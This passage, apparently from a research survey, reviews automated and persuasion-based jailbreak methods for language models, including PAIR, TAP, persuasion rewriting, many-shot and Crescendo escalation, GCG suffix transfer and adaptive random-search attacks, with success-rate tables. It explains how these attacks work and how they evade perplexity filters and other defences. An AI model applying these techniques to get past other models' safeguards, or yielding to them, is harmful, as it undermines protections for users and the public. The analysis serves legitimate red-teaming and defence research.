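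However, a capable translator might also produce a good jailbreak of its own when given a harmful request and some odd words. A fair test would have it translate random strings or suffixes that don't work, and check whether those translations succeed less often. Similarly, AutoDAN (Zhu) shows that readable text can raise the probability of the target, but an unreadable suffix with the same effect may work differently.

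### Low perplexity without meaning

All these attacks show that a perplexity filter can't stop jailbreaks in general. In the Gemini study mentioned above, of instructions hidden in emails, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against Actor Critic, an attack that produced readable text. Handwritten jailbreaks never had high perplexity.

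An attack may not have to be meaningful to get past a filter. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows with a harmless example that perplexity and meaning are only loosely related. Under GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" has one of 237. "This film is goodd" has a perplexity of 1,045, although the typo leaves the meaning intact. A filter with a threshold between 237 and 1,045 would reject the sentence with the typo but accept the one with the opposite meaning.

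Alon and Kamfonas's prompts with meaningless rows of exclamation marks had perplexities below 18, lower than those of the readable prompts from AutoDAN (Liu). An optimiser that has to keep perplexity low may therefore produce repetitive or formulaic text instead of sensible prose, which is presumably why FLRT penalises repetition separately.

### Comparing attacks at equal fluency

Most of the comparisons so far compare unrestricted GCG with attacks designed to be fluent. They show that GCG fails against a filter it wasn't built to pass, but not whether fluent attacks are better when every attack has to pass the same filter. Boreiko and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*.

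Their filter uses a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it by counting pairs in a large text corpus. If "the" occurs 10,000 times and "cat" follows it 50 times, "cat" has a probability of 0.005 after "the". The filter uses no neural network, so it is the same whichever model is under attack. It is also easy to inspect. For example, when GCG attacked Llama 2 and had to pass the filter, its successful suffixes contained a larger share of pairs typical of Reddit than the corpus as a whole.

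Boreiko and colleagues set the filter's threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary prompts passed. This cut the success rate of unmodified GCG almost to zero. They then restricted five attacks to candidates that pass the filter. The adapted GCG, for example, makes only swaps that keep the suffix below the threshold. They tested the attacks on 300 HarmBench requests, mainly against Llama and Gemma models.

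PRS, which uses random search to find a suffix inside a handwritten template, had the highest success rate. GCG also did better than the three attacks designed for fluency: AutoDAN (Liu), BEAST and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. On models with safety training, most attacks succeeded on at most half of the requests, and only PRS and GCG kept a high success rate.

This result weakens the view that automatic attacks had to become readable to survive filtering. It also contrasts with Jain and colleagues' experiments, in which GCG failed when a perplexity term was added to its loss. Strictly limiting which swaps are allowed seems to work better than using a weighted sum of two losses.

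The ranking is weaker evidence about coherent and incoherent jailbreaks. The most successful attack, PRS, mixes the two kinds by putting its suffix inside a human-written prompt, so its lead can't be credited to gibberish alone. Also, "equal fluency" here means only that neighbouring tokens commonly occur together, which can be true of a suffix that makes no sense as a whole.

Boreiko and colleagues also adapted PRS to the kinds of filter proposed by Alon and Kamfonas and by Jain and colleagues, using Llama 2 to compute the perplexity. On 50 requests, PRS succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% with each filter. The attack needed about four and a half times as much compute against the Llama 2 filters as against the bigram filter. A researcher with limited compute could easily have concluded that the Llama 2 filters were more secure.

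A stricter threshold does reduce attack success. When the bigram filter rejected 5% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.1%, PRS struggled to exceed 25% on Llama 2. But those ordinary prompts were mostly English, and even at the 0.1% setting the filter rejected 29% of the HarmBench requests in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English, because the corpus contained few of the bigrams found in those languages.

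## Language models, persuasion and conversation as sources of coherent jailbreaks

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, October 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which a second language model rewrites the whole request. Most of the readable attacks described so far instead add text to the request, and many choose that text by its effect on the probability of a target opening. PAIR needs only the target model's replies, so it also works on closed commercial models.

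### PAIR: a model that rewrites and retries

PAIR uses an attacker model, a target model and a judge. For each harmful request, it repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes a prompt meant to get the request answered.
2. The target answers the prompt.
3. The judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it is, the search stops.
4. Otherwise the prompt, the answer and the verdict go into the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

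The attacker keeps this whole history, while the target sees each prompt in a fresh conversation. The attacker's standing instructions are to use role-play, a logical argument or an appeal to authority, and they include examples with explanations of why they might work. With each new prompt, the attacker also explains how the prompt improves on earlier ones. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel and stopped each after three prompts, so one request could take at most 90 queries.

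"Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" tests PAIR on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker. It compares PAIR with ten popular handwritten jailbreaks, such as DAN, and with GCG on the models whose weights were available.

| Target | PAIR | Queries per successful PAIR attack | GCG | Handwritten jailbreaks, average of ten |
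|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | – | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | – | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | – | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | – | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – | 0% |

PAIR's "twenty queries" figure covers only the attacks that worked. On GPT-4, the 48 successes took about 1,140 queries, and the 52 failures would have used their full 90 each, or 4,680 more. That makes about 120 queries per jailbreak found, still far fewer than the roughly 256,000 that GCG used per request.

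Chao and colleagues attribute the poor results on Llama 2 and Claude to extensive safety fine-tuning. Their judge, Llama Guard, may also have lowered the figures, because it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks in a set of 100 labelled examples. They chose this open model, which classifies messages as safe or unsafe, because it wrongly accepted only 7% of the failed attacks in that set. GCG's 2% success rate on Llama 2 is far below the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported, so the test conditions clearly have a large effect.

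The conversation between the two models contributes less than the design suggests. Most successes came on the first or second prompt, and in very long runs the attacker kept repeating itself. Starting 30 separate conversations seems to matter more than refining the prompt in any one of them. In a separate test on Vicuna, removing the example jailbreaks from the attacker's instructions lowered the success rate from 93% to 76%, while removing the written assessment lowered it only to 87%.

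Role-play was by far the most productive of the three instructions. PAIR found 82 jailbreaks on Vicuna with role-play alone and 88 with all three. It thus automates much of what people who wrote DAN prompts did by hand, and presumably exploits the same competing objectives.

### TAP: branching, pruning and memory

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., December 2023) turned PAIR's separate conversations into a search tree. In its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes four variations of each current prompt. An evaluator model deletes the variations that no longer ask for the original information. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. If no answer scores 10, the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round, for up to ten rounds.

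Deleting off-topic prompts saves queries. Suppose the request is for forbidden recipe X, and one variation asks about the history of X instead. The target would probably answer, but the answer would be useless, and the prompt might take one of the ten places in the next round.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 AdvBench requests, using Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator for both.

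| Target | TAP success | TAP queries | PAIR success | PAIR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

TAP usually succeeded more often than PAIR and used fewer queries. On Claude 3 Opus it used twice as many queries as PAIR, which may explain some of its higher success rate there. Llama 2 resisted both methods.

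Mehrotra and colleagues tested how much TAP's branching and off-topic check each mattered by removing one at a time and attacking GPT-4 Turbo again. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the whole attack up to 40 times per request to make up for the smaller number of prompts. Without the off-topic check, the success rate fell to 72% and the average number of queries more than doubled, to 55.4. They suggest that off-topic prompts sometimes took all ten places, leaving no useful prompts to refine.

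The success rates may be somewhat too high because GPT-4 both stopped the search and scored the result. In Chao and colleagues' comparison of judges, GPT-4 accepted 16% of the answers that human experts did not count as jailbreaks. A search that stops at the first accepted answer gives the judge many chances to make this mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed answers, 30 failed answers have about a 45% chance of producing at least one false success. Mehrotra and colleagues also rated the answers by hand and reported qualitatively similar results.

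They then used Llama Guard to replace each target's harmful answers with a refusal. TAP's success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 90% to 84%. On GPT-4o, its success rate stayed about the same, but TAP needed 50 queries per request instead of 16.

PAIR and TAP both start each request with an empty history, so they can't reuse what they learned from earlier ones. AutoDAN-Turbo, a later method, stores strategies that worked and retrieves them for new requests. Despite its name, it is more similar to PAIR than to AutoDAN (Liu), which uses genetic search.

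### A taxonomy of persuasion

PAIR's attacker had three broad strategies to choose from. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy of 40 persuasion techniques in 13 groups, drawn from research on how people influence one another. Some are fairly respectable, such as citing evidence, appealing to shared values or asking for a small favour before a large one. Others are threats, false promises and misrepresentation. Each entry has a definition and a harmless example of someone using the technique to persuade a smoker to quit.

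Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to apply the techniques automatically, rewriting a request according to a named technique. They trained it on 120 rewrites of the same harmful request, three per technique. The model could also rewrite other requests, and 92.9% of its rewrites used the intended technique correctly.

They first used it to produce 33,600 prompts from 42 requests across 14 categories of prohibited use, and sent these to GPT-3.5. The model had refused all 42 plain requests, but persuasion succeeded some of the time in every category. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective techniques, working more than 60% of the time in some categories, while threats generally did worse. The best technique also depended on the request. Logical appeals worked well for unauthorised legal advice but less well for political campaigning, where negative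 emotional appeals were more effective.

In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the rewriter again on 230 prompts that had worked in the first. They tried one technique after another on each of 50 AdvBench requests, starting a new conversation each time, until GPT-4 gave an answer the highest score for harmfulness. One pass through all 40 techniques counted as one trial. These are the results after three trials:

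| Attack | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| GCG, with prompts for closed models found on open ones | 16% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Persuasion worked within ten trials on at least 92% of requests to Llama 2 and both GPT models. Llama 2 had resisted PAIR and TAP, so its resistance to readable attacks depended partly on which attack the researchers tried.

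Three trials allow up to 120 prompts per request, and ten allow up to 400. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, about 1.8% would be enough to reach 88% in 120 attempts. Some techniques did much better than that in the first experiment, so the table probably reflects both persuasion and repeated attempts. Separating the two would require a control that sends the plain request 120 times.

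Zeng and colleagues also suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade because they understand the arguments better. The evidence is thin. After three trials, persuasion had worked on GPT-4 for only one more request out of 50 than on GPT-3.5. Claude is a clearer exception. Zeng and colleagues suggest that its training with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person compares the answers, may explain this, but they did not test the explanation.

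### Readable prompts can be brittle too

Paraphrasing and random edits stop some coherent jailbreaks, even though they leave the meaning of the prompt mostly intact. SmoothLLM, which takes a majority vote over randomly edited copies of a prompt, cut PAIR's success from 88% to 39% on Vicuna and from 48% to 25% on GPT-4. It did even better against GCG, whose success on Vicuna fell from 56% to 5%. A perplexity filter reduced GCG's success on Vicuna to 3% but left PAIR's at 81%.

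Zeng and colleagues tested similar defences against persuasion after ten trials:

| Defence | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Rephrasing the prompt | 34% | 58% | 60% |
| Splitting the text into different tokens | 24% | 62% | 76% |
| Randomly swapping characters, as in SmoothLLM | 92% | 76% | 80% |

The result for different tokens on Llama 2 is odd, because this defence changes no words. If the attack worked purely through its argument, it should still have worked. Zeng and colleagues think GPT models cope better with altered text than the small Llama 2 does. It may also be that PAIR and the persuasion attack both stop at the first success, which may well be a prompt that only just works, so a slight change can restore the refusal. Similarly, when Hughes and colleagues sent a successful scrambled request again, it usually failed.

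Chao and colleagues' tests used prompts from attacks on undefended models. An attacker who ran PAIR against the defended model might do better, because the attacker model could discard prompts that the defence stops.

### Measuring the effect of persuasion

A group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School used matched pairs of prompts to measure how much a persuasive phrase changes a model's answer. Trying hundreds of prompts doesn't measure this, because it shows only whether an attack can eventually succeed. The group included the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* describes the seven principles of persuasion they tested.

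In the preliminary experiment of *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. They paired each prompt that used a principle of persuasion with a control prompt that did not. In the authority pair, the request came with a recommendation from a famous AI developer in the persuasive prompt and from someone who knew nothing about AI in the control. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

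The larger experiment is in Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. It tested three newer models with reasoning switched on, so that they produced intermediate text before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All the requests were for ways to make regulated substances. The team chose six that the models had neither always refused nor always explained in a pilot test. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, which makes

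$$3 \times 6 \times 7 \times 2 \times 500 = 126{,}000$$

A language model rated each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human raters. Overall compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | Insults, GPT-4o mini, 2025: control | With the principle | Regulated substances, three models, 2026: control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
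| Commitment: agreeing to something smaller first | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Unity: a shared identity, such as family | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof: others do it | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Authority: an expert asks or vouches | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity: time is short | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Liking: praise | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity: returning a favour | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |

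In the 2026 study, compliance rose for all seven persuasion principles on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. This is good evidence that the social content of a prompt affects refusal. The overall effect was smaller than in the first study, but the second used harder requests as well as different models, so models may not have become more resistant. The models did identify the flattery as an attempt at persuasion in some of their reasoning.

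The increase in compliance depends on how firmly a model refuses to begin with. An increase from 35.3% to 51.3% multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.9, which in the odds formula from the first section is equivalent to reducing the reward gap by about 0.66 when $\beta = 1$. If the same factor applied to a request that a model answers 0.1% of the time, compliance would rise only to about 0.2%. Choosing substances in the middle range of compliance made the effect easier to measure, but the result gives little evidence about requests that models nearly always refuse.

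The control prompts worked between 19% and 57% of the time for the same models and substances, so the neutral wording around a request often mattered more than the principle added to it. In the published example, the control for commitment is the bare question. If that was true throughout, asking plainly worked 47% of the time, more often than the persuasive prompts for authority, unity, liking or reciprocity, even though each of these improved on its matched control. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking of the principles, because the effects varied with how they worded each one.

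The control for scarcity put the question into a data format that programs use to exchange messages, and it worked 54% of the time without mentioning a deadline. This resembles mismatched generalisation. Attacks that rewrite a harmful request as a poem raise the same issue with style. The request stays readable and may keep its whole meaning, but few safety training examples are likely to be in verse.

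Meincke and colleagues think persuasion works because human text is full of people deferring to experts, returning favours and keeping commitments, and because human feedback then rewards polite and cooperative answers. They consider this the most plausible explanation but don't test it. If they are right, preference training would have two opposite effects, since the same comparisons that teach a model to refuse might also teach it to respond to social pressure. Comparing one model before and after RLHF could show whether this happens, but Meincke and colleagues tested only finished commercial models.

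### Long prompts and gradual escalation

Commitment had the largest effect in the 2026 experiment, but its persuasive and control versions also differed in conversation history. In the persuasive version, the conversation already included the model's answer to an easier question about a related substance, while the control had no earlier exchange. Some of the increase from 47% to 83% may therefore come from the model continuing a conversation in which it has already complied, much as a model continues after the agreeable opening in prefix injection.

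Many-shot jailbreaking uses this kind of continuation within one long prompt. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. The probability of a harmful answer grows with the number of examples $n$ according to a power law:

$$-\log P(\text{harmful answer}) \approx a\,n^{-b}$$

With invented values of $a = 8$ and $b = 0.5$, one example gives a probability of about 0.03%, 16 examples give 14% and 256 give 61%. Best-of-N follows a law of the same form, but its $N$ is the number of separate attempts, whereas here all the examples are in one prompt. Wolf and colleagues' mixture argument also predicts that longer prompts are more likely to succeed. In its simplest version, where each sentence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, the rise is much steeper than a power law.

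Crescendo spreads the attack over several turns. The attacker begins with harmless questions about a subject and moves toward the forbidden request in small steps, often by asking the model to build on its previous answer. To get forbidden recipe X, the attacker might ask first about the history of the dish, then about its general chemistry, and finally for the method.

A standard safety test would miss Crescendo because the test sends one prompt in an empty conversation and scores one answer. Crescendo's early questions are harmless, and models should answer them. The last question may look innocent by itself because it refers to earlier turns without repeating their content. A single-prompt test also gives the attacker no chance to reword a refused request or split it into parts. Many-shot jailbreaking fits into one prompt, but a test made up of short requests will miss it too.

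### Cisco's multi-turn tests

Widely used benchmarks such as HarmBench test models with single prompts. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each model and carried out 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. They tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product may add.

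| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar results on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks worked more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. The success rate of multi-turn attacks on the other four Claude models was between 13.0% and 16.2%. Each model faced only about 466 multi-turn attacks, so a rate of 11% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, and small differences in this range could be due to chance.

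Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single prompts on Amazon's three Nova models. This is puzzling because an attacker with several turns can always open with the best single prompt, so extra turns can't make an ideal attacker weaker. The multi-turn attacks in the test must have left out whatever made the single prompts effective against Nova. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of conversation with differences between the two sets of attacks, even for the models on which multi-turn attacks succeeded more often.

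Conley and Chang divided the multi-turn attacks into five main strategies. Role-play succeeded most often, at 29.9% across all models, and Crescendo least often, at 20.0%. Success rates varied much more between models. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 90 percentage points apart, so a developer's choices seem to matter more than the attacker's choice among these strategies.

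One of those choices is whether to turn reasoning on, which halved the multi-turn success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast. This result is compatible with the Wharton experiment, which showed that persuasion still has an effect with reasoning on but didn't test models with reasoning off.

In Cisco's earlier tests of eight open-weight models, multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, with a maximum success rate of 92.78% on Mistral Large-2, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* gives the lowest multi-turn rate as 25.86%, on a small Google model. Conley and Chang also cite a 2025 experiment by Singhania and colleagues in which models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns than to single prompts.

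### The skill and money an attack takes

PAIR doesn't require the imagination it used to take to write a good role-play prompt, or the large GPU and model weights that GCG needs. Against Vicuna, PAIR found a jailbreak in 34 seconds on average, at a cost of about $0.03 for access to the models, while GCG took 1.8 hours per attack and used 72 GB of GPU memory. The persuasion experiments require even less equipment, since anyone can claim to be an expert or ask for something smaller first.

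The attacker model doesn't have to be as capable as its target. In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, Vicuna-13B jailbroke GPT-4 on 90% of requests, although GPT-4 itself served as the evaluator. When Chao and colleagues tried three attackers on Vicuna, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5, the largest of the three, on 69%. They suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and its trouble keeping to the required output format.

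Zeng and colleagues also found that models with safety training often refused to rewrite harmful requests. They fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting, but noted that a model without safety training might need only instructions. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) instructs WizardLM-Uncensored, an open model without the usual refusals, to write one version of each request for each principle of persuasion. A company that trains its own model to refuse such work can therefore do little to stop attackers from using a different one.

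Attackers can also learn from experience. Zeng and colleagues' second rewriter, an early example, learned from prompts that had already worked. Conley and Chang describe GALA, a 2025 agent that learns both general strategies and ways to adapt them during a conversation. It succeeded more than 90% of the time within five turns against the models its developers tested. STING, from 2026, extends multi-turn attacks to agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. It divides an illicit task into steps and adapts its follow-up requests to what the agent does.

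A commercial provider may notice an account that keeps rewording the same forbidden question. A conversation that gradually leads up to the question is harder to notice, because the provider wants its model to answer most of the messages.

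## Whether suffixes transfer, and whether RLHF resists them better than supervised fine-tuning

A suffix that transfers lets an attacker do all the trial and error on an open model and send a commercial provider only the finished prompt. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that GCG suffixes often transferred to commercial models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of open models and found transfer unreliable. The suffixes had hardly any effect on models trained with RLHF or DPO, which raised the possibility that preference optimisation, unlike supervised fine-tuning, protects against them.

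### GCG's original transfer results

Zou and colleagues searched on several models at once to find suffixes that would transfer. They made two suffixes using the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third using those models plus two sizes of Guanaco. Each search used 25 requests and ran for 500 steps. They then tested the suffixes on 388 new requests.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
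|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four prompts | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

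The paper's introduction reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. Another passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and neither set of figures quite matches the table. The 84% is too high for GPT-4, and the 2.1% applies only to Claude 2.

These headline rates are also for an attacker who can try four prompts per request. Each of the three original suffixes, used alone, succeeded less than 48% of the time on every commercial model. PaLM 2 had more chances to fail than the others because Zou and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt, or up to 32 per request, and counted a success if any complied.

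In the search on four models, success on black-box models rose during the first half and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models was still slowly decreasing. The suffix was apparently becoming too specialised to the source models. Joining the three suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the longer prompt and returned a request for clarification.

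Zou and colleagues guessed that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna is roughly a distilled copy of it. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and in computer vision, attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. They proposed testing this by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. They found that suffixes optimised on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers had the highest average success across a set of black-box models, but that average doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack. Claude's low figures may also be partly due to a content filter that seemed to screen messages in its chat interface.

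The wording of the request still mattered when a suffix was present. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, for example by asking for a tutorial instead of instructions, and got nearly all of them to work.

### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues used 13 open models. Six had gone through preference optimisation for safety: two sizes each of Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, and two versions of Starling. The other seven were two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, plus Koala, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5.

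They took 25 requests from a curated version of AdvBench, since the original is repetitive (25 of its requests contain the word "bomb"). Llama Guard judged the answers. For each suffix they reported the change in attack success rate,

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max\big(0,\; \text{ASR with the suffix} - \text{ASR without it}\big)$$

*GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026), a study of suffixes found by genetic search, shows why the compliance rate without a suffix must be subtracted. One model complied with 92.88% of harmful requests without a suffix and 90.93% with a readable one, so a success rate above 90% was no evidence that the suffix worked. Llama complied with 5.96% without a suffix, 19.60% with readable suffixes and 11.96% with meaningless ones.

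Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes on each of the three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that had performed best for Zou and colleagues. On all six preference-optimised models, the average change in attack success rate was close to zero. Results were inconsistent even among models without preference optimisation. Some suffixes transferred to MPT, Koala and Guanaco-7B, but OpenChat was an exception.

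When Meade and colleagues went back to random AdvBench requests, 500 steps and the original rule for counting successes, they got results similar to the original experiment's on Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They concluded that their findings differed from the original mainly because they had tested more models, especially ones trained with preference optimisation.

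Nor is the failure specific to gibberish. Suffixes from BEAST and prompts from AutoDAN (Liu), which is readable, also transferred poorly to the preference-optimised models. Transfer could be oddly good elsewhere. AutoDAN (Liu) prompts made on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 46.7% of requests to Vicuna itself and 97.3% of requests to Guanaco-7B. (These are plain success rates, and Guanaco answers many harmful requests anyway.)

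### Attacking the models directly

A suffix might fail to transfer because the source and target models are too different. Meade and colleagues therefore ran GCG directly on the preference-optimised models, for up to 24 hours per suffix.

On Llama 2 13B, the average gain was only 4.0 percentage points. Two of the three suffixes failed on every request, so the third must have gained about 12 points, or three of the 25 requests. Suffixes found on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 didn't work on the other, although the same company had trained both in much the same way.

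They then ran the same search on models aligned by supervised fine-tuning alone. These included Vicuna, Koala, and several models they trained themselves from the pretrained Llama 2 7B. They trained Saferpaca-7B on ordinary instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples, SelfAlign-7B on answers that a base model had written by following a short list of human guidelines, and DistilLlama2-7B on the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat.

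These three fine-tuned models refused nearly as reliably as the preference-optimised ones on ordinary safety benchmarks, and DistilLlama2 gave fewer harmful answers than one version of Starling. But after 100 steps of GCG, suffixes had raised the attack success rate by at least 40 percentage points on every fine-tuned model that Meade and colleagues tracked. The same number of steps produced no increase on Llama 2 7B Chat or that version of Starling.

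DistilLlama2 is the most informative case. It started from the same pretrained weights as Llama 2 7B Chat and learned to give similar answers, including refusals, but it did not become as resistant to suffixes. A benchmark of harmful requests without suffixes would not have shown this difference.

Suffixes that worked on the fine-tuned models also worked on requests that weren't used to find them. On four of these models, the increase was larger on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the original 25. The suffixes also worked on hate speech and controversial topics, and less strongly on a set of harmful questions from Anthropic's data. But most of these requests were similar in length and style, so it's unclear how well the suffixes would work on longer ones.

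### Why preference optimisation might help

The two training losses suggest a possible explanation. Supervised fine-tuning makes compliant answers less likely only indirectly, by making refusals more likely. Preference optimisation compares answers, so it can make a compliant one less likely directly. In RLHF the model also generates answers during training, so it can receive a low reward for the harmful answers it is inclined to give.

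Suppose fine-tuning leaves a model with a 1% chance of opening its reply with "Sure" after a harmful request. GCG's loss on that token is $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6. If preference optimisation then multiplies the odds by $e^{-10}$, the loss rises to about 14.6, and the suffix has to raise the log-odds of "Sure" by 10 more to reach the same probability. A search that succeeds within a few steps on the first model may run out of time on the second.

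On this account, the protection is a matter of degree and depends on the lower odds carrying over to prompts that contain gibberish. They may not carry over, because preference data contains hardly any gibberish, as Kumar and colleagues pointed out.

Meade and colleagues ran one controlled test of the training method. They trained one copy of a small pretrained model, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, by supervised fine-tuning and another by DPO, both on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. GCG broke both copies equally fast, and the final increases in success rate were similar. They suggest that the model was too small, or the dataset too limited, for DPO to work properly. That may well be right, but the remaining evidence that preference optimisation resists suffixes better comes from comparisons in which other things differed too.

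One difference between the models is who developed them. The resistant models came from a handful of developers, and several had gone through extensive human red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers so that developers can train against them. Saferpaca, by comparison, was trained on 2,000 safety examples. Llama 2 Chat also went through supervised safety tuning before RLHF, so comparing it with Saferpaca sets a large amount of both kinds of training against a small amount of supervised tuning alone.

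The models' system messages also differed. Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat received a long one with instructions to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna and Guanaco received a short one with no mention of safety. This might explain why OpenChat resisted transferred suffixes despite being trained without preference optimisation. But it can't explain all the results, because Gemma resisted without a system message, and Meade and colleagues trained DistilLlama2, Saferpaca and SelfAlign with Llama 2's message.

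The result also depends on the attack. Meade and colleagues say they are claiming only that GCG rarely finds transferable suffixes for these models, not that none exist. The later methods ATLA and AmpleGCG did much better, both succeeding on at least 99% of requests to Llama 2 7B.

### Adapting the attack to each model

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, went further and broke nearly every model they tried. They used the same broad method for most models but adjusted it whenever a model resisted. The standard version has three parts:

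1. A handwritten template surrounds the request with rules about how the answer must begin and which words it must avoid, much like prefix injection and refusal suppression.
2. A random search, like the one for invisible suffixes, finds a 25-token suffix that makes "Sure" more probable as the first word of the answer.
3. For harder requests, the search starts from a suffix that already worked on an easier one. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this self-transfer.

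The search needs output probabilities but no gradients, so it also worked on OpenAI's models, whose interface revealed the 20 most probable tokens. These are the success rates on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | – | 100% |
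| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with its own template | 72% | – | 100% |

The Llama models ran with Meta's safety prompt. The standard template never worked on GPT-4o, and adding random search helped little, so the researchers wrote another template, using the model's probabilities as a guide.

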